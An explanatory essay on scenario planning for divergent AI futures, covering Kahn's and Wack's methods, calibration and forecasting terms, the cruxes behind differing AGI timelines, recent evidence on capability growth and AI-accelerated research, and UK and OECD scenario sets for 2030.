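# Planning with divergent AI scenarios: wildcards, hype and calibration

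## Forecasts, scenarios and plans

Scenario planning means writing several contrasting accounts of how events could go and testing decisions against all of them. Military analysts in the United States developed it in the 1950s, and oil-company planners made it famous in the 1970s. Researchers now propose it for artificial intelligence (AI), where informed people's expectations for the next decade range from a plateau to systems that surpass humans at nearly every cognitive task. Governments and firms have to make decisions about schools, power stations, armies and laws before that disagreement ends.

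The method depends on distinguishing between forecasts, scenarios and plans. A forecast states how likely an event or value is by a given date. For example, a forecaster might put a 30% chance on a country employing a quarter fewer clerical workers at the end of 2030 than at the end of 2026. After that date, people can check the employment statistics to see whether it happened.

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, which planners write to test their plans. It need not be the most likely way. In one scenario, firms stop replacing departing clerks in 2027, and AI systems take over invoicing and scheduling in 2028. School-leavers in small towns are affected first, and by 2029 payroll taxes no longer cover the pension bill. The chance of this particular sequence is far below the 30% chance that clerical employment falls by a quarter, because that fall could happen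 in many other ways. A second scenario, in which AI tools spread and clerical employment holds steady, belongs beside it. A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios like these.

The plan is what the labour ministry does in response. It might fund a small retraining scheme now, draft a law on longer unemployment benefit to hold in reserve, and agree to review the plan if clerical vacancies fall for three quarters in a row. Vacancies are an indicator, something observable now that is more likely under some scenarios than others. The three-quarter fall is a trigger, an observation that the ministry has agreed in advance will start a review or an action.

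Nobody could have derived that plan from the 30% alone. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, point out that a decision-maker who hears of a 20% chance learns little about whether any particular action would change it.

It is also unclear how far the number can be trusted. A casino faces risk in the strict sense, since it knows every possible outcome and the probability of each. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. The larger questions about AI involve deep uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

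Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, such as how often a country has lost a quarter of its clerical jobs within four years. A wildcard is an event that people judge improbable beforehand but that would have a large effect, such as a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips. Hype means claims or expectations that go beyond what the evidence supports.

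Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, though some writers use a different threshold. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a system with a time horizon of five hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

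### Kahn at RAND

Herman Kahn came to scenarios through a problem in weapons procurement. In the 1950s he worked at RAND, which advised the US Air Force on weapons that would be used five, ten or fifteen years later. *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) used the B-36 bomber to show how badly such planning could go wrong. The bomber's designers, working during the Second World War, assumed that the enemy would be Germany and then Japan, that the aircraft would carry high explosives, and that propeller-driven fighters would be the main danger. None of the analyses that set its range, weight, altitude and speed allowed for atomic bombs, Russia as the enemy, jet fighters and guided missiles, overseas bases or new refuelling techniques. Any one of these changes might have made the aircraft worthless or far more valuable.

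They thought a better forecaster would not have solved this, because although each particular surprise is improbable, there are so many possible surprises that some are bound to arrive. "Nothing is more improbable than the absence of improbable events," they wrote. They therefore wanted designs that would work well in many different circumstances, and they called the search for them contingency planning.

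In their teaching example, a planner has $150 million to protect a bomber force and can spend it on area defences, local defences near the target, or shelters for the aircraft. The enemy may send a small, medium or large attack. The best split against a small attack is $72 million, $25 million and $53 million respectively, while the best choice against a large attack is to spend everything on shelters. The table gives the percentage of the force that survives under each design. The last row is a compromise of $30 million, $30 million and $90 million, in the same order.

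| Design | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the small attack | 69.5 | 39.1 | 15.8 |
| Best for the medium attack | 68.1 | 39.9 | 19.5 |
| Best for the large attack | 51.3 | 31.1 | 26.4 |
| Compromise | 66.2 | 38.2 | 23.6 |

A planner who prepares for the large attack but faces the small one keeps 51.3% of the force, when the best choice would have kept 69.5%. The gap of 18.2 percentage points is the regret, which is the loss from the chosen action minus the loss from the action that would have been best in the scenario that occurred. The compromise is not the best design in any column, but its regret never exceeds 3.3 points. It is therefore a robust action, meaning one that does acceptably well in most or all scenarios.

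The figures are invented. When asked where the underlying curves came from, Kahn and Mann answered, "We just drew them." They also acknowledged that the compromise rested on a judgement. No design came within 5% of the best against all three attacks, so they relaxed the standard for the large one, but conceded that there was just as good a case for relaxing it elsewhere. They then let the enemy fire missiles from beyond the reach of the local defences, which was not on the list. Survival in the small attack dropped from about two thirds to 48%. A design can be robust across every scenario in a set and still do badly in a future that nobody wrote down. The residual is the share of probability that a planner keeps for such futures.

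Their second remedy was to delay the choice. An air force that does not know whether it will want a slow long-range aircraft or a fast short-range one can develop both on paper, and perhaps as mock-ups, before committing. They argued that this costs millions, while the wrong fleet costs billions.

Kahn's stories grew out of the same work. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. The word "scenario" already meant the outline of a play or film plot, and Kahn's scenarios were similar. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) defined them as attempts to describe a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Writing one forces analysts to deal with details they could skip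 in an abstract discussion, and it exposes the branching points where a decision could change the course of events. It also counters what Kahn called "carry-over" thinking, the habit of assuming the future will be just like the present.

Critics complained that scenarios could be so far from reality that they mislead. Kahn replied that a scenario is not a tool for prediction, and that nobody can be sure it departs from a reality that has not happened yet. The reply is fair, but it gives planners no test for telling a useful improbable scenario from a silly one. Kahn advised only that they aim for plausibility without limiting themselves to what seems most plausible.

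### Wack at Shell

From 1971 to 1981, the economist Pierre Wack ran the division of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell that studied its business environment. Since 1965 Shell had planned with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that such forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. Managers come to rely on them, but the forecasts fail at major shifts, when a company needs them most. As one example, he noted that in the summer of 1981 the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

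Shell's long-range studies suggested that such a shift was coming in oil, from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. Wack's team, which knew of Kahn's method, tried scenarios instead, but the first attempts failed. The planners varied obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and the producing countries' taxes, and presented top management with four consistent futures that the managers could not use.

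Shell's managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on an exploratory well, so uncertainty alone did not frighten them. But in drilling they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures and familiar ways to spread the risk. Wack concluded that the scenarios had presented them with raw uncertainty, without any such structure. In the terms used above, the managers were good at handling risk but now faced something closer to deep uncertainty.

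In the next round, Wack's team first separated what earlier events had already settled from what was still open. Wack compared the settled part to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which a flood is sure to reach the cities downstream within days. The team asked what each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start to fall, so it had reason to prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to pump all that the importers wanted. Meanwhile, the importers' demand was growing faster than ever. A supply disruption looked almost certain, and only its date and severity remained open.

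In September 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios. The first contained the disruption, which they timed for 1975, and varied the response to it. The second described worlds without the disruption, to show managers what their existing plans took for granted. One of these worlds needed what the team called three miracles. Explorers would have to find enormous new reserves in every oil region at once, the producing countries would have to deplete their oil to suit their customers, and no war, accident or jump in demand could occur, because there would be no spare capacity to cover it. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough oil. If there were only three regions and their results were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Millett records that Wack refused on principle to attach probabilities to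 scenarios, but Wack willingly used one to argue against a scenario he thought impossible.

The oil embargo came in the autumn of 1973, two years before the date Shell's scenario team had given. This is the founding success story of corporate scenario planning, and it comes largely from Wack, who ran the project and wrote about it twelve years later. But he estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had acted on the 1972 scenarios. The rest found them interesting and carried on as before. He concluded that even a well-made document achieves nothing unless it changes how decision-makers see the world.

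For 1973, his team therefore treated the disruption as the expected course. It added two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the disruption by five and fifteen years, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for it too early. Like Shell, most companies that write scenarios find it difficult to base real decisions on them, according to the management magazine strategy+business.

### The proposal for AI

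Kahn and Wack both turned to scenarios because they distrusted planning for a single expected future. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to keep using AI forecasts, but "as scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". They also advise planners to prepare for futures that are plausible, consequential and challenging without first agreeing on how probable each one is. They compare this to the way defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely.

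To follow this advice, the labour ministry has to choose its scenarios. The RAND study is of limited help with one end of the range, because it mentions a long stagnation of AI as a possibility but does not develop it. The ministry must also decide which surprises to prepare for, and which claims from AI companies and their critics to believe. It needs to settle whether the 30% forecast belongs in the plan, and how to tell whether the forecaster deserves trust. It also has to decide what to fund this year, before any of the scenarios has had time to come true.

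## Why expectations about AI diverge

Some apparent disagreement among informed people disappears once forecasters specify which event they are predicting a date for. The rest concerns unsettled questions of fact, and the labour ministry's scenarios need to cover both sides of each.

### Same words, different milestones

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of advanced AI into three stages. First, a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Firms then build it into products and everyday work. Finally, its effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure. For example, an AI system might be able to run a payroll office in 2028, employers might adopt it widely in 2032, and clerical employment might begin to fall in 2035.

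Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while economists forecast when it will affect the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. Gaps this long have happened before. In American manufacturing, productivity did not rise across the sector until two to four decades after factories began adopting electric power. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

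Small changes in wording can also move a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues polled AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (published in 2025). The median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the "full automation of labor", the median date was 2116, 69 years later, even though machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues interpret the second milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which could explain some of the gap. But they also note that different framings of a single milestone shift the answers by ten to 15 years. A poll in 2022 had produced dates of 2060 and 2164, so the forecasts moved 13 and 48 years earlier in one year.

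The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer dates. The institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). In April and May 2026, it asked them when they expected a commercially available AI system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

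Those dates assume that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The experts gave that an 80% chance, and 2050 is their median date if it happens. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Likewise, their conditional forecast of 25% by 2039 becomes 20%, and 75% by 2065 becomes 60%. These products are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, but they imply that the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. A footnote to the institute's summary defines the milestone differently, as AI that exceeds the *top* human performance on most non-physical tasks. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord says that using the same words to forecast different things is a common mistake in the field.

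Better definitions would not make forecasters agree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the panel's first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Experts' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for the other half. A ministry that relied on one expert would still have to plan for that expert's uncertainty.

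Sarma and colleagues trace the factual disagreement to three cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's forecast: whether present methods can reach AGI, how fast AI spreads through the economy, and how fast capability grows once AI systems do AI research.

### Whether present methods are enough

Some people think that present methods, scaled up and incrementally improved, will be enough to reach AGI. Their argument starts from scaling laws. As developers add data and computing power, the errors that AI models make in training fall along a predictable curve. This pattern has held across several orders of magnitude, and there is no known reason for it to fail at a particular size. The same models have also become competent at programming, mathematics and medicine, which suggests that they learn something general.

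The opposing camp doubts that the curve leads to general intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that models trained to predict the next piece of text lack an internal model of the physical world and cannot plan properly. He proposes a design that would instead learn abstract representations by observing the world. Other critics point to the limited supply of training text. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear whether text written by AI can replace it. Some in this camp expect a few targeted inventions to close the gap in the 2030s, while others expect a wholly new approach to take until the 2050s or later.

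The best-known evidence is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR measures mostly on software tasks. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of a little over three at the older pace and ten at the newer one. It would reach one working month, about 160 hours, around August 2027 at the newer pace and around May 2028 at the older one.

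The level of the horizon is less certain than its growth. METR's earlier tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the November pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so errors in the level matter much less to a planner than a change in the trend would.

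*METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had made quick gains by spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The post argued that those gains would shrink once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

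Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, however, and doubts about present methods remain strongest where it can't. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement. Its staff considered none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Results vary even within AI research. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed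 46% of research tasks lasting several hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

These weaknesses are real, but they were observed in models at one date. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on the hard-to-score tasks. The crux depends on whether judgement keeps improving or levels off while coding improves quickly.

Sarma and colleagues would look for the answer in models that cost $10 billion or more to train. If these models reliably handle unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long projects, the case for present methods becomes much stronger. If they stay brittle despite the extra compute, the evidence favors LeCun's side. But Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that claims of "exponential" progress or of a "wall" are hard to test because no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas one degree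 Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Opponents would do better to agree on particular tasks. One candidate is the share of AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff find useful, since it started at zero.

### How fast AI spreads through the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. Someone who agrees with them can still expect very capable systems soon, but thinks employers, regulators and courts will determine how fast those systems change the economy.

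Before an employer can replace a payroll clerk with an AI system that can do all of the clerk's tasks, someone has to connect the system to old databases, decide who is liable when it underpays staff, satisfy the auditors and negotiate with the union. A better model shortens only some of these steps. Automating physical work also requires robots and factories, which take time to build. Sarma and colleagues add that public opposition could slow adoption further, especially where AI threatens jobs.

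People who expect AI to spread quickly think that comparisons with older technologies overlook AI's ability to help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories to make use of electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI system could write the software that connects it to the payroll database, learn the office's habits and train the remaining staff. Firms that adopted it would undercut those that waited, and rival governments would face similar pressure to adopt it. If they are right, AI would remove many of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

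The studies that Sarma and colleagues collect mostly favour slow diffusion, though they are old by the standards of this field. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities and worse work on tasks outside them. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed they had worked 20% faster. Researchers in Denmark found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. None of the people studied had access to anything like the systems of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how those systems affect productivity. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is still relevant, because much of the evidence for fast progress comes from people reporting how much AI helps them.

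More recent signs point the other way, but they come from the software industry. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead noted in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". One such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. Programmers can adopt AI unusually easily because they already work on computers, can test what it produces and often choose their own tools. Payroll offices and hospitals have few of these advantages.

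The disagreement over how quickly AI will be adopted may be the hardest to settle in advance. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend on retraining and reorganisation, so measured productivity stays flat or dips before it rises. Both camps would therefore expect weak productivity figures in the early years. The fast camp can also argue that figures from today's systems are no guide to systems able to install themselves. A comparison between sectors would be more informative than a national average. If heavily regulated employers began to adopt AI as quickly as software firms have, that would be evidence against slow diffusion where the case for it should be strongest.

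### How fast capability grows when AI does the research

AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. If AI takes over most of their research, each generation could help build the next one sooner. Researchers use "takeoff" for the growth in capability after AI reaches human level.

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would be gradual, with AI accelerating research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and with visible effects at each step. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any past growth of the world economy. Those who expect a rapid takeoff think that AI improving AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks inside a company,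 before outsiders notice.

Others expect bottlenecks to slow progress. A laboratory with a million artificial researchers would still have to wait for its experiments to run on a limited number of chips, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made. On this view, a decade or more could pass between fully automated research and superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds people in virtually every domain.

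Until recently, there was little data on this argument. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI also expected overall progress to accelerate less than its counts of code and experiments would suggest.

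Two months later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and observed no bottleneck that would prevent more of it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

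For the fast-progress camp, the most important evidence of the year was a calculation by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They published it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Several simple extrapolations from different measures put that date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

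The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then had second thoughts. His main objection, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), is that METR measured the automation of AI research, which many people with longer timelines already accept could come soon. They doubt the next step, because an AI that excels at AI research may still lack the data to excel at medicine or management, and METR's findings provide no evidence about that.

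Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration AI caused. Laboratories need compute for experiments as well as for training. If Anthropic's experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, one model predicts progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that a company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question about this trade-off, and the median answer was 40% of headcount. By the same method, that answer implies that AI makes individual work about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

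The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this purpose, because the company's researchers compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an AI system from December 2025, rather than with no AI. Tadepalli also expects the true effect to be somewhat higher. Still, the argument weakens the 1.7 estimate considerably, because we can't tell what caused a doubling of progress from the doubling alone.

Tom Davidson, who built an influential model of takeoff in 2023, takes a position between them. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. His view of the second has changed less. A doubling of progress without faster growth in compute counts against the view of some economists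 that scarce compute would cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour. It does not rule out a compute shortage that starts to matter later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. He concludes that fully automated AI research will come sooner than he had thought, but that what follows "could go either way".

The share of AI research that AI systems perform is the obvious indicator of accelerating progress, but it is flawed. Sarma and colleagues point out that laboratories may need ever more automation just to keep progress at its present rate. A better test would track the rate of progress alongside experimental compute, to show whether progress still accelerates when compute stays on trend. Only the companies have those figures. Independent access like METR's visit to Anthropic could supply them, but the results would have to be published with fewer redactions.

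### Which positions the new evidence strains

Sarma and colleagues group expert opinion into three archetypes, each a combination of answers to the cruxes. The table shows the two ends of the second archetype, the paradigm-shift advocates, separately.

| Archetype | Present methods | Spread through the economy | Takeoff | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Enough, with small improvements | Probably fast | Compressed by AI-driven research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
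| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Need targeted inventions | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Face fundamental limits | No fixed view | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | May advance quickly | Slow | May stay inside laboratories | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The case made by the sceptical end of the paradigm-shift camp has weakened the most since 2025. Anyone who expected progress to stall soon has to explain why the time horizon now doubles about twice as fast as it did on average from 2019 to 2025. Sceptics can still make the narrower claim that present methods will master work with checkable answers long before work that depends on judgement.

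The early dates predicted by scaling maximalists now look more plausible, even though the reasoning behind them looks weaker. In the version of their view that Sarma and colleagues describe, extra compute drives progress and better algorithms are incidental. Yet METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration at Anthropic. A planner who accepts the early dates should therefore be wary of using the size of training runs as the main indicator of progress.

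The panel's median of 2050 also needs care, because the Forecasting Research Institute collected it six months before METR's findings. The same experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. On 8 May, before the poll had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The institute would probably get earlier dates if it asked again today. But an underestimate on software tasks does not show how much the panel misjudged *every* non-physical occupation, and the panel's definition is demanding.

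Economic sceptics have the least reason to revise their view, because nearly all the new evidence concerns what AI can do and how quickly laboratories improve it, while their claim concerns its effect on workplaces such as payroll offices and hospitals. AI could advance quickly and the sceptics could still be right, which may be the most awkward combination for the ministry. AI systems could surpass people at most office work inside a few companies while clerical vacancies, the indicator the ministry chose to watch, remained steady.

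## How a set of AI scenarios is built

Scenario builders start from questions they cannot settle, combine the possible answers, and keep a few combinations that differ from one another. The labour ministry already has two such questions: how capable AI will become and how quickly employers will adopt it.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the standards that analysts usually apply to scenarios. A scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision, and different enough from the organisation's expectations to challenge them. The scenarios in a set should differ in structure, rather than all being variations on one base case.

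### Two axes and four stories

In the simplest method, workshop participants pick the two questions they consider most uncertain and give each two opposite answers. They then arrange the answers in a grid and write a story for each of the four combinations. The ministry's grid might look like this.

| | Employers adopt AI slowly | Employers adopt AI quickly |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves slowly | Payroll offices in 2030 work much as they did in 2026 | Firms use existing tools to avoid replacing departing clerks |
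| AI improves quickly | AI companies automate their own office work, but clerical vacancies elsewhere hold steady | Most payroll offices close before the ministry can retrain their staff |

Four stories are easy to remember and discuss in a meeting. The grid also forces the ministry to write about rapid progress with slow adoption, a combination its vacancy indicator would miss.

Two axes, however, leave out every other uncertainty. The ministry's grid leaves open whether a few American companies control the best systems, whether those systems are safe enough to run a payroll unsupervised, and whether displaced clerks find other work. The writers have to settle these points to tell a story, and they may do so without noticing. They could add axes, but each new two-ended axis doubles the number of combinations. Three axes give eight and five give 32, which is too many to plan against.

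### Crossing five uncertainties

General morphological analysis starts with many combinations of outcomes and discards most of them. Analysts list the uncertainties and define the possible outcomes of each. They then compare the outcomes in pairs, rule out pairs that cannot coexist, and choose contrasting scenarios from the remaining combinations.

The UK Government Office for Science followed these steps for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). It built the set quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit and consulted more than 70 experts. It began with 27 narrow uncertainties, such as compute constraints and public sentiment, and grouped them into five broader ones: capability, access to AI systems, safety, level of use and global cooperation.

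The office then gave each of the five an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The capability axis ran from AI that still answered requests under human oversight to an early form of AGI that could set its own goals and act in the physical world. Two outcomes per axis gave the office 32 combinations to filter. It admitted that this was unrealistically simple, but it wanted a manageable number and planned to restore the detail later.

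Judging whether five outcomes form a coherent future is hard, so the experts compared outcomes two at a time. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, which makes 40 judgements. If the experts decide that people would never build unsafe AI into their daily lives, they rule out every future with both low safety and high use. That removes eight futures, because each of the other three axes has two possible outcomes (2 × 2 × 2).

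Some analysts grade each pair instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which builds scenarios of humanity's technological future, grades each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). A language model supplied arguments about each pair, but people made the final assessments.

The UK tests reduced the 32 combinations to 13. A few rejections are enough to do this. Suppose, hypothetically, that experts ruled out the high ends of capability and access occurring together, and did the same for access and safety, safety and use, and use and cooperation. Exactly 13 combinations would remain, so four judgements out of 40 would have eliminated 19 futures. One mistaken ruling can therefore wrongly exclude many futures.

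Experts then voted on the 13 and helped choose five that were diverse and interesting enough to use. The office scored each from 1 to 5 along every axis, which allowed intermediate positions again, and wrote the full narratives.

### The June 2026 revision

The first set of scenarios looked dated after three years of AI progress. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) kept the method but changed the axes. The most useful change for a labour ministry was separating labour displacement from adoption, since a firm can use AI heavily without cutting staff. The office also moved constraints such as compute and data into the capability axis and renamed safety "security".

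Each of the six axes now has a five-point scale, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible combinations. Testing the levels of two axes at a time takes 375 judgements, because there are 15 pairs of axes with 25 combinations each. The office reports no new count of combinations, no shortlist and no second vote. It says it updated the evidence and the axes, rewrote every scenario, and then tested the drafts in expert workshops and peer review. Four of the five new scenarios have clear predecessors in the old set, so the office appears to have revised its earlier selection instead of filtering all the combinations again.

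An annex explains how each uncertainty tends to affect the others. Higher capability, for example, tends to concentrate access in the companies that can afford the computing power. It also tends to weaken security, because safeguards lag behind, and to intensify rivalry between countries. The annex treats these as tendencies with exceptions, so it is a looser test than striking out pairs.

The office grouped the scenarios into three capability trajectories. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If it continues, AI matches most people at most of these tasks. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The first two trajectories contain two scenarios each, and the third contains one.

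| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These are the scores in the scenario narratives. The annex on changes since 2023 gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.

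The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy show why displacement needed its own axis. AI has the same capability score in both. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most tasks, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and overall unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and most of the profits go overseas.

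The scores also give one measure of how different the scenarios are. No two scenarios share a score on more than one axis, so together they contain 75 of the 375 possible pairings of outcomes, the most that any five scenarios could.

The set still has a gap that matters to the ministry. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5, so none combines rapid progress with slow adoption. The 2023 set did include that combination. Its scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but the Government Office for Science merged it into Take-Off, which scores 4 for adoption. The office acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would be adopted more widely, and that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could prevent this. The ministry could fill the gap by writing a scenario with the AI systems of Augmented Growth but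 an adoption score of 1 or 2.

Other changes show how quickly judgements about plausibility can shift. The lowest capability score now describes systems that write nearly all code and are substantially better than those of 2026. In 2023 the lowest outcome was gradual improvement in systems that responded to requests. The office also raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the scenario about mass job losses, because it decided that losses on that scale would require many more firms to adopt AI. The earlier version had passed the 2023 consistency tests with a middling score.

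### Sets from the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios that differ mainly in the pace of AI progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues built the scenarios from a literature review, expert interviews and extrapolated trends. Like the UK office, they assigned no probabilities.

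Each scenario has scores from 1 to 5 for nine abilities, including language, problem solving and physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level. The scenarios also come with arguments for and against them. The argument for a stall is an analogy with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The arguments against a stall are that some new algorithms will probably appear by 2030 and that further scaling should bring at least incremental gains.

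A single scale from stalled to accelerating progress cannot show AI improving at some things and not others, so Hobbs and colleagues added two variants to each scenario. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", progress stalls overall, but problem solving rises from 2 to 3 because developers train systems intensively in areas such as coding. In "Simple Robots", progress slows, but physical manipulation and robotic intelligence both rise from 2 to 3. The second variant would be useful to a ministry worried about warehouse workers, even if it used none of the others.

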